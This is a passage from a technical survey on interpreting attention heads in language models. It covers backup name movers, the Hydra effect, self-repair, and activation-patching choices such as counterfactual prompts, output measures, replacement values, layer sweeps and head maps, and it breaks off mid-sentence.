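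Theoretical work offers reasons to expect surplus heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, as long as no head becomes too small. According to the paper, this predicts both specialised heads and heads that can be safely pruned. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), all but about one head per hidden feature in the data can be pruned without significant loss. The pruning procedure rescales the remaining output after each removal to keep its overall strength constant. If two heads write the same vector and their contributions add up, rescaling compensates for the loss of one of them, so a head can count as prunable even if it was contributing its full share.

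### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a more detailed case because researchers know what its heads do. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28, about 11% of its original 2.57. (Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 comes from a different set of prompts.) Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the eight backup name movers. When they removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

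Wang and colleagues describe the backups as taking over from the name movers, but a head can react only to heads in earlier layers:

| Backup heads | Name movers in the same layer | Name movers they could react to |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | 9.6, 9.9 | None |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 11.2, 11.9 | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

Six of the eight backups share a layer with a name mover. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are better described as always writing a contribution, which later processing may weight more heavily once the name movers are removed. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0. Only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of any of the three.

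Another experiment by Gong and colleagues shows that some heads do change their outputs when the name movers are removed. They removed the name movers and held a set of later-recruited heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell sharply. Holding a layer-9 head this way has no effect, because removing the name movers doesn't change its output. The drop must therefore come from heads in layers 10 and 11 whose outputs would otherwise have changed.

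The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, may also reduce the effect of removing the name movers. If they suppress the right answer less when the name movers are absent, its logit partly recovers without any backup head becoming stronger. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that earlier work explained part of the backup behaviour this way.

### The Hydra effect

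McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and named it after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family language model with 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. They removed whole attention layers, not single heads, by replacing a layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They averaged each removal over 15 replacements because individual results were noisy.

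"The Hydra Effect" compares each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer with its ablation effect, which is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than in the intact model, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

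They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later attention layers and MLPs. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was also highly predictable there. At layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation for its loss.

The compensation came from two sources. Later attention layers sometimes added more in favour of the answer, which is the Hydra effect in the narrow sense. Late MLPs, meanwhile, often push against the model's preferred answer, and they pushed less when the attention layer that favoured it was gone. McGrath and colleagues call this opposing activity erasure. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes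 the response:

$$\text{logit with the component} = x - 0.7x = 0.3x, \qquad \text{logit without it} = 0$$

The loss is $0.3x$ instead of $x$, so 70% of the direct contribution appears repaired, although no component has replaced it. In the Chinchilla model, later attention layers contributed more to the response to early removals, but by layer 23 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues say they disprove this, but their result shows only that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

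The experiment shows that even removing all the heads in a layer together can understate what they contribute. Because it removed whole layers, it does not reveal how heads within a layer share a function.

### Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time and used text from The Pile, a large and varied training corpus, instead of prompts built for one task. Their models included several from the Pythia family, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. For each token they compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

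$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads matter on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct contribution was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Repair also varied greatly between tokens. The same head could lose most of its contribution on one token and hardly any on the next, and sometimes removing it made the correct answer more likely. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct contribution was often significant but was not clearly related to the effect of removal. The 70% repair found for the middle layers of the Chinchilla model on factual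 prompts therefore does not apply to every late head.

Because repair is incomplete, it is less of a problem when the goal is only to identify which heads belong to a circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, so those heads may still rank highest even if repair greatly reduces their measured effects. The ranking is less reliable for heads near the cut-off, because it can depend on how strongly the model repairs each one.

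#### Normalisation

Part of the repair does not involve any later head or MLP but comes from the final normalisation (LayerNorm or a close variant). Let $S$ be the factor by which it divides the residual stream in the intact run and $S'$ the factor after the removal. For a head whose output only reaches the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

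Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and the remaining contributions to the logits are scaled up. If one token is 10 logits ahead of another, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2. A head's direct contribution is often below 1 logit, so this increase can offset much of the drop caused by removing the head.

The Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, yet Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, 99% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation. Setting another last-layer head's output to zero could raise the correct logit, although the head had been contributing to it.

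Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. This figure depends on Rushing and Nanda's decision to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which they made because the raw ratios were sometimes extreme. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

This effect is probably small for the layer-9 backups in the IOI circuit, since a ratio of 1.02 increases a head's contribution by only 2%. Removing three strong heads may change the scale more than removing one, but rescaling of this order would not make an insignificant head important. Gong and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's backups stood out more when normalisation was held fixed.

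#### Later neurons and heads

MLPs also supply part of the compensation, through the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had described. Rushing and Nanda traced this part to individual neurons and found that a few account for much of it. When they removed head 30.8 from Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for 10% of the head's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. Many of the compensating neurons opposed the answer in the intact model and opposed it less after the removal. The most responsive neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

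It is less clear why later heads sometimes take over. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally damages parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when damaged. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks leave a signal in the residual stream until a head performs them. If the usual head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support, they fed the backups the residual stream that the IOI name movers read, and the backups began to move names. They also found that the backups move names in some ordinary text. But previous token heads and induction heads did not seem to have such backups.

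Rushing and Nanda say that the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups. This is true of the backups in layer 11 but not of 9.0 and 9.7, so a signal that the name movers add or remove cannot explain the behaviour of all eight.

### Five induction heads in one layer

The cleanest cases for this problem would have several heads with the same function in one layer. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports such a cluster in a 114-million-parameter model. The model uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory. Each layer compresses the residual stream into one short vector per token, from which all its heads derive their values and most of their key information.

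The model has 24 layers of eight heads. S and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which is the typical pattern of an induction head. All five heads they classified as induction heads were in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient to gather these heads in one layer, but acknowledge that they trained only one such model and no comparable model with standard attention. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because three of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9) also share a layer, and that circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has standard attention.

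S and colleagues classified the five heads by attention pattern and did not remove any of them, so the study does not show that the heads substitute for one another. The heads gave between 19% and 25% of their attention to the relevant token, whereas the strongest previous token head gave 97% to its target. The five heads' contributions could add up, each head could be sufficient on its own, or the heads could copy different information. Removing the heads one at a time and all together would distinguish some of these possibilities.

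### The claim about even-numbered heads

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) makes a much stronger claim about heads in one layer. When asked in a question-and-answer format whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly chose 9.11, but it answered correctly when the prompt was worded slightly differently. Sandoval recorded layer 10's attention in the successful run and transplanted it into the failing one, which corrected the answer. He then transplanted only some of the layer's 32 heads. According to the paper, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads always repaired the error, but no set of seven did, and neither did any combination of odd-numbered heads.

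If this were right, it would be a striking example of interchangeable heads. The paper's own account gives several reasons for caution:

- **Single heads.** One figure shows every even head repairing the error by itself, while the table and the main text say that no single head does.
- **Number of tests.** Sandoval says that he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That would take more than 6.5 million runs, but the paper reports a total of just over 3,000 trials and a few hours of computing.
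- **Repetition.** The model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer each time. A thousand repetitions then amount to one observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% has little meaning.
- **Prompts.** An appendix gives, as the wording that works, the same question-and-answer format that fails every time in the main text.
- **Generality.** Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The error occurred in two of them, and the transplant repaired one.

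The division into even and odd is also hard to explain, because training does not depend on how the heads are numbered. If 16 of the 32 heads acquired the function at random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. An indexing mistake or some other artefact seems more likely unless another team replicates the result.

Even if the counts are correct, they do not show that the model needs a quorum of eight heads. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 1 logit and each transplanted head reduces this lead by 0.13. Seven heads reduce it by 0.91, and the model still prints the wrong answer. Eight reduce it by 1.04, and the answer changes. The success rate jumps from 0% to 100% although every head contributes the same amount and the contributions are additive.

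This explanation is demanding too, because it would require the heads to be almost equally strong. For every set of seven to fail and every set of eight to succeed, the seven strongest heads together must contribute less than the eight weakest. If the heads varied more in strength, some sets of seven would succeed and the curve would rise gradually.

Sandoval instead explains the threshold by five features that the model needs for comparing numbers. Each head supposedly activates two or three of them, so that eight heads are guaranteed to activate all five, but seven are guaranteed to activate only four. However, some sets of seven, or even of two or three, should activate all five by chance, which contradicts the reported 0%. Measuring the logit difference as one adds heads would be more informative than counting right answers. A steady rise through zero would mean that the heads' contributions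 add up, while a sudden jump when the eighth head is added would point to a threshold inside the network.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The direct measurements of self-repair by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda extend to models with about 7 billion parameters, and Sandoval's model has 8 billion. Gong and colleagues also tested their search for backup heads on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the heads it selected made an incomplete circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

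Not every head is redundant at this scale. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) removed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit arithmetic problems. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by at most 2%, but removing one head in layer 17 lowered it from 74.8% to 53.4%, so no other head fully replaced that one. The experiment doesn't show which of the 976 heads were unused and which were backed up by other heads.

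A group of heads can also look redundant when it plays no part in the behaviour. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics in models with up to 80 layers. No single attention head accounted for the wrong sign. In the Qwen model, zeroing all heads in layer 77 at once corrected none of the 44 errors in one set or the 147 in another. If heads within that layer had been compensating for one another, removing them together should have had some effect, unless later layers compensated for the loss.

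## Setting up the comparison and locating the layer

If an experimenter replaces the outputs of all the heads in a layer and the model's answer stays the same, the layer may play no part in the behaviour, or the experiment may have failed to detect its part. Which is more likely depends on the counterfactual prompt, the output measure, the replacement value, and whether the experimenter replaced the heads' full outputs or only their attention patterns. A poor choice can also make heads look redundant when their contributions are additive.

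### The counterfactual prompt

Activation patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark and recalls its location. A component that promotes place names in general would do the same on both English prompts, so the second comparison would miss it.

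The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" allows several counterfactuals, which test different steps:

| What changes | Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | Place of the repeated name in the first clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name in the second clause | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | First instead of second |
| Mary and John trade places throughout | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Second, as before |
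| All names | When Alice and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to | None | No name occurs twice |

Suppose a head marks the repeated name by its position in the first clause. If only the name in the second clause changes, the mark changes from "second" to "first", so replacing the head's output has an effect. If Mary and John trade places throughout, the repeated name is still the second one, so the head writes the same vector in both runs and replacing its output does nothing. With this swap, two heads that both mark the name this way would look irrelevant even when replaced together. The name movers write different names in the two runs of either comparison, so both comparisons can detect them.

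Changing only the second-clause name hides any step that happens before that name. The two prompts are identical up to that point, and tokens can't receive information from later ones, so every component produces the same output at the earlier tokens in both prompts. In the IOI circuit, the previous token heads act at the token after the first "John", so replacing their output there has no effect. Swapping the names throughout the prompt makes this step visible again.

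Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences show what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a broad set of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. The researcher then replaces all components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour remains.

### The output measure

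The logit difference and the probability of the right answer are two common measures. A third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved. If token $t$ has probability $P(t)$ in the intact run and $Q(t)$ after the replacement, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

As the earlier example of two heads that each add 4 to the logit difference showed, probabilities can make additive heads look redundant. The KL divergence distorts the result even more. Let each head add 1 instead, with nothing else favouring either name and no other token receiving any probability. The removal test then gives:

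| Measure | Loss with one head removed | Sum of the two single losses | Loss with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The heads' effects on the logit difference add up. On the other two measures, removing both heads causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, as would also happen if each head backed up the other. The distortion is worst for the KL divergence. If the probability of "Mary" is $p$ and removing heads lowers the logit difference by a small amount $\delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$, so doubling $\delta$ roughly quadruples the divergence.

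Measures also differ in how well they detect heads that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored one head output at a time in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 IOI prompts. Their counterfactual prompts changed only the name in the second clause. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative name movers when they measured logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured probability.

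A likely reason is that a probability near zero can't fall much further. If "Mary" starts at 2% in the counterfactual run, a head that raises its log-odds by 1 brings it to 5.3%, and a head that lowers them by 1 brings it to 0.7%. The heads are equally strong, but the first changes the probability by 3.3 points and the second by only 1.3. The KL divergence has a different drawback in the removal test. It can never be negative, so it rises whether the removed head helped or hindered the answer.

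Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, but it doesn't capture anything that affects both names equally. It would therefore miss a head that makes the model more likely to predict a name of any kind. Studying that step requires another measure, such as the logits of names compared with those of other words.

### The replacement value

Zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with a counterfactual value can give different results for the same heads. In the OR readout $\min(1, A + B)$, where heads A and B each write 1 on the behaviour prompt, the output is 1 when both heads are intact.

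| Replacement value | Where it might come from | Output with one head replaced | Output with both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero ablation, or a prompt without the relevant information | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A mean over prompts, half of which elicit the behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | A counterfactual that calls for the other name | 0 | −2 |

With a replacement value of 0, the heads look redundant, which is correct for this readout. With 0.5, even replacing both heads has no effect, so they look irrelevant. With −1, each head looks necessary, because the replaced head cancels the other one. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem with the mean by averaging over prompts in which no name occurs twice, so none of them elicits the behaviour.

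Resampling takes the replacement value from a randomly drawn prompt and repeats this for many draws. This keeps the head's output realistic, but some draws may contain the right answer, so their average can understate the effect. A mean need not resemble any output the head produces, and zero can be even further from normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that zero ablation in particular can put the network into states it does not normally reach. Zero ablation also tends to cause more of the self-repair that comes from the final normalisation.

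Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the important input tokens instead of writing a counterfactual prompt. When Zhang and Nanda did this for the IOI task, they detected different heads than they had with counterfactual prompts. On two of the three measures, head 0.10 appeared to hinder the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling the repeated name. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noisy run. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms, but call their evidence tentative.

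Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer counterfactual prompts, because one can change a single property and hold the rest fixed. In reviewing earlier work, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the replacement method can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. If heads look redundant with one replacement value, it is worth repeating the test with another.

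### Attention patterns, head outputs and positions

A head's output depends on both its attention pattern and the vectors it reads. Let $A$ and $X$ be the pattern and the residual stream on the behaviour prompt, and $A'$ and $X'$ those on the counterfactual prompt. Replacing only the pattern gives $A' X W_V W_O$, while replacing the full output gives $A' X' W_V W_O$.

For an ideal name mover, which would attend only to the indirect object, the effect of transplanting the attention pattern depends on which of the two IOI counterfactuals that call for "John" is used. If only the second-clause name changes, the head's attention moves from the first name to the second. Transplanting that pattern makes the head read "John" in the behaviour prompt and write "John", as transplanting its full output would. If the names trade places throughout, the head attends to the first name in both runs, so transplanting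 the pattern does nothing, but transplanting the output still makes the head write "John". A sweep over attention patterns would then miss a layer that a sweep over head outputs finds.

One also has to choose the token positions at which to replace head outputs. Zhang and Nanda replaced each head's output at all positions. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and S-inhibition heads act at the last token, the duplicate token heads at the second "John", and the previous token heads at the token after the first "John". Replacing outputs only at the last token therefore tests the final steps and leaves the earlier ones intact. Corresponding words must be at the same token positions in the prompts, or the value recorded for one word ends up at another.

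### The layer sweep

A layer sweep applies the removal test to each attention layer in turn. With $x$ for the behaviour prompt and $x'$ for its counterfactual, one can carry it out as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and calculate the total effect, $Y(x') - Y(x)$.
2. Record the output $s_\ell(x')$ of attention layer $\ell$ on the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the behaviour prompt again, replace the layer's output with the recorded one, and let all later layers compute as usual.
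4. Divide the resulting change by the total effect:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{Y(x, s_\ell(x')) - Y(x)}{Y(x') - Y(x)}$$

5. Repeat this for every layer and many prompt pairs, and calculate an interval for each share.
6. Replace neighbouring layers together and compare the joint effect with the sum of their single effects.

A share of 1 means replacing the layer changes the output as much as changing the whole prompt. The share can be negative if the layer works against the behaviour, or exceed 1 if other parts of the network normally counteract it.

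Dividing the average layer effect by the average total effect is safer than averaging the shares of individual pairs, which gives a pair that hardly responds to the change of prompt as much weight as one that responds strongly. Suppose one pair has a layer effect of 1 and a total effect of 4, and another has 0.1 for both. The average of their shares is 62.5%, but the ratio of the averages is 1.1/4.1, or about 27%.

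One can compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples its source prompts 1,000 times to get 95% intervals for activation patching. If many prompts come from the same few templates, as in IOI, resampling whole templates gives a better estimate of how well the result might generalize to new sentences. With a dozen or more layers, some will look significant by chance unless one corrects for the number of tests.

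The joint test in the last step can show how layers depend on each other. If two layers can compensate for each other, replacing both does more damage than the sum of the losses from replacing each alone. If one layer acts entirely through the other, replacing either causes the same loss as replacing both, so the sum counts that loss twice. Because of these dependencies, the shares of different layers need not add up to 100%.

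A restoration sweep runs in the opposite direction and can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored component carries the results of all the earlier computation it has read. Restoring one late layer can therefore bring back the behaviour even though several earlier layers were needed to produce that layer's output. The restoration sweep finds where the result is available, while the removal sweep finds more of the steps that led to it.

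### Why the layer effect does not depend on how heads divide the work

Re-splitting the work among a layer's heads changes the results of single-head tests, but it leaves the layer effect unchanged.

To prove this, let $r(x)$ be the residual stream that the layer reads, and let $F$ stand for everything the network does after the layer has added its output. Then

$$Y(x) = F\big(r(x) + s(x)\big), \qquad s(x) = \sum_h \text{head}_h(x)$$

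and replacing the layer's output gives

$$Y(x, s(x')) = F\big(r(x) + s(x')\big)$$

Re-splitting gives a second network with the same sum $s$ for every input. It does not change the earlier layers, which determine $r$, or the later layers, which determine $F$. Both formulas therefore give the same values in the two networks, so the total effect and the layer's share of it are also the same.

Replacing the output of head 1 alone gives

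$$F\big(r(x) + s(x) - \text{head}_1(x) + \text{head}_1(x')\big)$$

which does depend on the split. In the earlier numerical example, removing head 2 had opposite effects in the two networks. If all heads write 0 on the counterfactual prompt, replacing the whole layer lowers the total from 2 to 0 in both.

The result also helps when two attention patterns are nearly equal, as in the earlier example with weights of 1.00 and 0.98, because the layer effects then differ only as much as the two networks' totals do.

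The proof requires the replacement value to depend only on the layer's sum. This holds for zero ablation, for mean ablation over one set of prompts, and for resampling when all heads' replacement outputs come from the same prompt. If each head's replacement comes from a different prompt, the replaced sum mixes parts of different runs, and the result again depends on how the function is divided among the heads. The proof also covers only one layer at a time. Two networks that divide a function differently between layers 8 and 9 can have different layer effects even if they always give the same answers.

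### What a layer adds and what is already there

Patching a layer's attention output replaces only what that attention adds to the residual stream, whereas patching the stream after the layer also replaces everything that was already in it. Replacing the whole stream at every position always produces the full total effect, at any layer, because the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received on the other prompt.

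Patching the stream at a single position is more informative. In the IOI counterfactual that changes only the second-clause name, the two runs differ only at that name before the first layer, so patching there produces the whole effect. After the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction, so patching there does. The sweep shows roughly which layers move the information from the name to the final position.

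*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says patching results are usually presented as a line showing how the patched output changes with the layer. If the experimenter patched the residual stream, a high value at layer 11 need not mean that layer 11 computes anything relevant, because an earlier layer may have written the information into the stream, where it has stayed since. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. The sweep over attention outputs is the relevant one for choosing a layer whose heads one wants to separate.

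### Gender bias in GPT-2 small

Vig and colleagues ran an early sweep over the layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences from Winobias, a dataset about gender and occupations. In an example about a nurse and a farmer, they compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The mediator was the set of attention weights from the final pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

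Intervening on all heads in a layer at once had an effect concentrated in the middle layers. The heads with the strongest individual effects were also in the middle layers, and the first six heads selected in a search over groups of heads were all from layers 4 and 5. A model with random weights did not show this concentration, so it must come from training and not from the architecture alone.

The result depends on which component is treated as the mediator. When Vig and colleagues intervened on individual neurons at the profession word, using simpler sentences, the effect was strongest in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. The middle attention layers matter for deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but the association between an occupation and a gender is already present much earlier.

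### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a layer sweep for IOI. They replaced all 12 heads in a layer together, using 80 prompt pairs, and expressed the effect as a share of the logit-difference effect. The heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit help to interpret the values:

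| Attention layer | Share | Heads from the IOI circuit in this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Marginal | Previous token heads, duplicate token heads and three induction heads |
| 7 | 16.9% | Two S-inhibition heads |
| 8 | 22.3% | Two S-inhibition heads |
| 9 | 29.4% | Two name movers and two backup name movers |
| 10 | Small or slightly negative | One name mover, one negative name mover and four backups |
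| 11 | Small or slightly negative | One negative name mover and two backups |

Chouman and colleagues call the important heads in layers 7 to 9 name movers, but Wang and colleagues classify those in layers 7 and 8 as S-inhibition heads. The peak therefore covers two steps, turning attention away from the repeated name and copying the other one. The first step influences the answer largely through the second, so the layers' shares may overlap. Adding them to get 68.6% would be wrong without a joint test of the three layers.

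The low values for layers 10 and 11 are more surprising, because these layers contain at least eight of the circuit's heads. Chouman and colleagues consider the values consistent with backup behaviour, but cancellation could also explain them. Replacing all of layer 10 removes both name mover 10.0, which supports the answer, and negative name mover 10.7, which opposes it. These losses can offset each other, so a layer can contain strong heads even if its overall effect is near zero.

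The report of the experiment also has problems. Chouman and colleagues describe inserting activations from the counterfactual prompt, as in a removal test, but call the result the share of the effect "restored", which suggests the opposite direction. They give no intervals for the shares in their text. Their baseline is that random sets of heads of the same size recovered between −0.3% and 1.6%, but elsewhere in the paper, random sets of 7 and 15 heads recovered about 5% and 11%. A set of 12 should fall between those last two values, which would make the 16.9% at layer 7 much less distinctive. The peak at layer 9 is well above either baseline.

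Seven heads from layers 7 to 9, which the paper treats as the core of the circuit, together recovered only 11.7%, less than layer 8 or layer 9 did alone. If the two experiments are comparable, heads outside these seven contribute a good deal, and someone who tested only the familiar heads would have missed them.

### Pointing in a vision-language model

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) finds a group of heads in one layer directly from the sweep. Its main model, Molmo-7B, answers questions about images and can point at objects by writing their coordinates one after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues took two points, A and B, from such a sequence. While the model was writing the coordinates of A, they replaced its attention map over the image with the one from B, one layer at a time.

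To measure the effect, they added two logit differences: the original lead of A's coordinates over B's, and the lead of B's over A's after the replacement. Since the second is the negative of A's new lead, the score equals the total drop in A's lead:

$$\text{score} = \text{lead}_A(\text{before}) - \text{lead}_A(\text{after})$$

The score peaked sharply at layer 19, where the centre of the model's attention also matched the written coordinates most closely. Haputhanthri and colleagues corrected the significance level for 27 comparisons in the layer sweep. They then tested heads individually and found several in layer 19 with a significant effect. They called these search heads.

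Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, has similar heads. Blocking the strongest of these from attending to the image substantially reduced performance on the task, whereas blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect. This supports the claim that search heads matter, although the blocking experiment was not run on Molmo.

The image is the same at both points, so the heads can read the same image vectors, and replacing the attention map changes only which vectors they read. The distinction between pattern and output therefore matters less here than in IOI. But Haputhanthri and colleagues did not divide the score by a total effect, so the peak identifies the most influential layer but not what share of the behaviour passes through it. As with the five induction heads in one layer, the result also doesn't show how the search heads share the function.

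### When the sweep points to the wrong layer or to none

A function may be spread over several layers, none of which has a large effect alone. This may be true of the early layers in the IOI sweep. The duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 signal the same repetition as the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, so replacing one layer can leave the signal intact. Replacing these layers together would test this. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once gave a more pronounced peak than adding up their individual effects. But a wider window usually has a larger effect because it contains more of the network, so one should compare it only with windows of the same width.

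Later layers may also compensate for the replaced layer, as in the Hydra effect. If they restore 70% of the lost effect, a layer whose removal would otherwise account for a third of the total effect appears to account for only 10%. One can check for this by repeating the test with the later layers held at their values from the intact run. This second test omits all of the layer's normal influence through later layers, so it can only supplement the ordinary sweep.

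Sometimes a behaviour depends mostly on the MLPs. A well-known hypothesis is that language models recall facts mainly in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with 145 prompt pairs, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with random noise, but the peak was much weaker when they replaced the subject with another one. Across different window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

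Even the location found for an MLP function can depend on how one sets up the comparison. A sweep over attention layers alone may also find the layer that carries a fact to the end of the sentence but miss the MLPs that retrieved it. Repeating the sweep over the MLPs, with the same prompts and measure, shows whether attention is the right place to look.

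## Measuring one head at a time

After a layer sweep has narrowed the search to one layer, a researcher can build a head map, which is a grid with one cell per head. Each cell shows how much the output measure changes when the researcher changes only that head's output. The removal and restoration tests produce separate maps, which often disagree, partly because some heads share a function.

### Building the two maps

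Let $x$ be the behaviour prompt, $x'$ the counterfactual prompt and $Z$ the output of the head under test. For each prompt pair:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output measure and every head's output.
2. For the removal map, run the behaviour prompt once per head with that head's output set to its counterfactual value. The score is the loss, $Y(x) - Y(x, Z(x'))$.
3. For the restoration map, run the counterfactual prompt once per head with that head's output taken from the behaviour prompt. The score is the gain, $Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x')$.
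4. Average each score over all pairs and divide by the average total effect.

Making both maps takes 290 runs per pair for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 2,402 for GPT-2 XL. Mapping every layer helps because a head in another layer may be why a head in the chosen layer scores low.

In many current models, several heads share keys and values, so changing a shared value vector affects the whole group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's result just before it is multiplied by the output matrix. The output matrix is fixed, so this is equivalent to replacing the head's output. The paper also runs two controls. One takes the replacement from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, to check whether the effect depends on the specific tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads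 from outside the circuit. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if it exceeds the effects in both controls.

### What removal and restoration measure

As Makou and colleagues describe the usual reading, a loss under removal means that a component is necessary, and a recovery under restoration means that it is sufficient. Mediation analysis gives a more exact account. Take the change from the counterfactual prompt to the behaviour prompt. By Pearl's definition, the restoration score is the natural indirect effect of this change:

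$$\text{restoration} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x') = NIE$$

The natural direct effect changes the prompt but leaves the head at its counterfactual value, so $NDE = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x')$. Subtracting it from the total effect, $TE = Y(x) - Y(x')$, gives the removal score:

$$TE - NDE = Y(x) - Y(x, Z(x')) = \text{removal}$$

The removal score also equals minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. The removal test first came up in this form, in connection with aspirin and the drug.

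The two scores differ by

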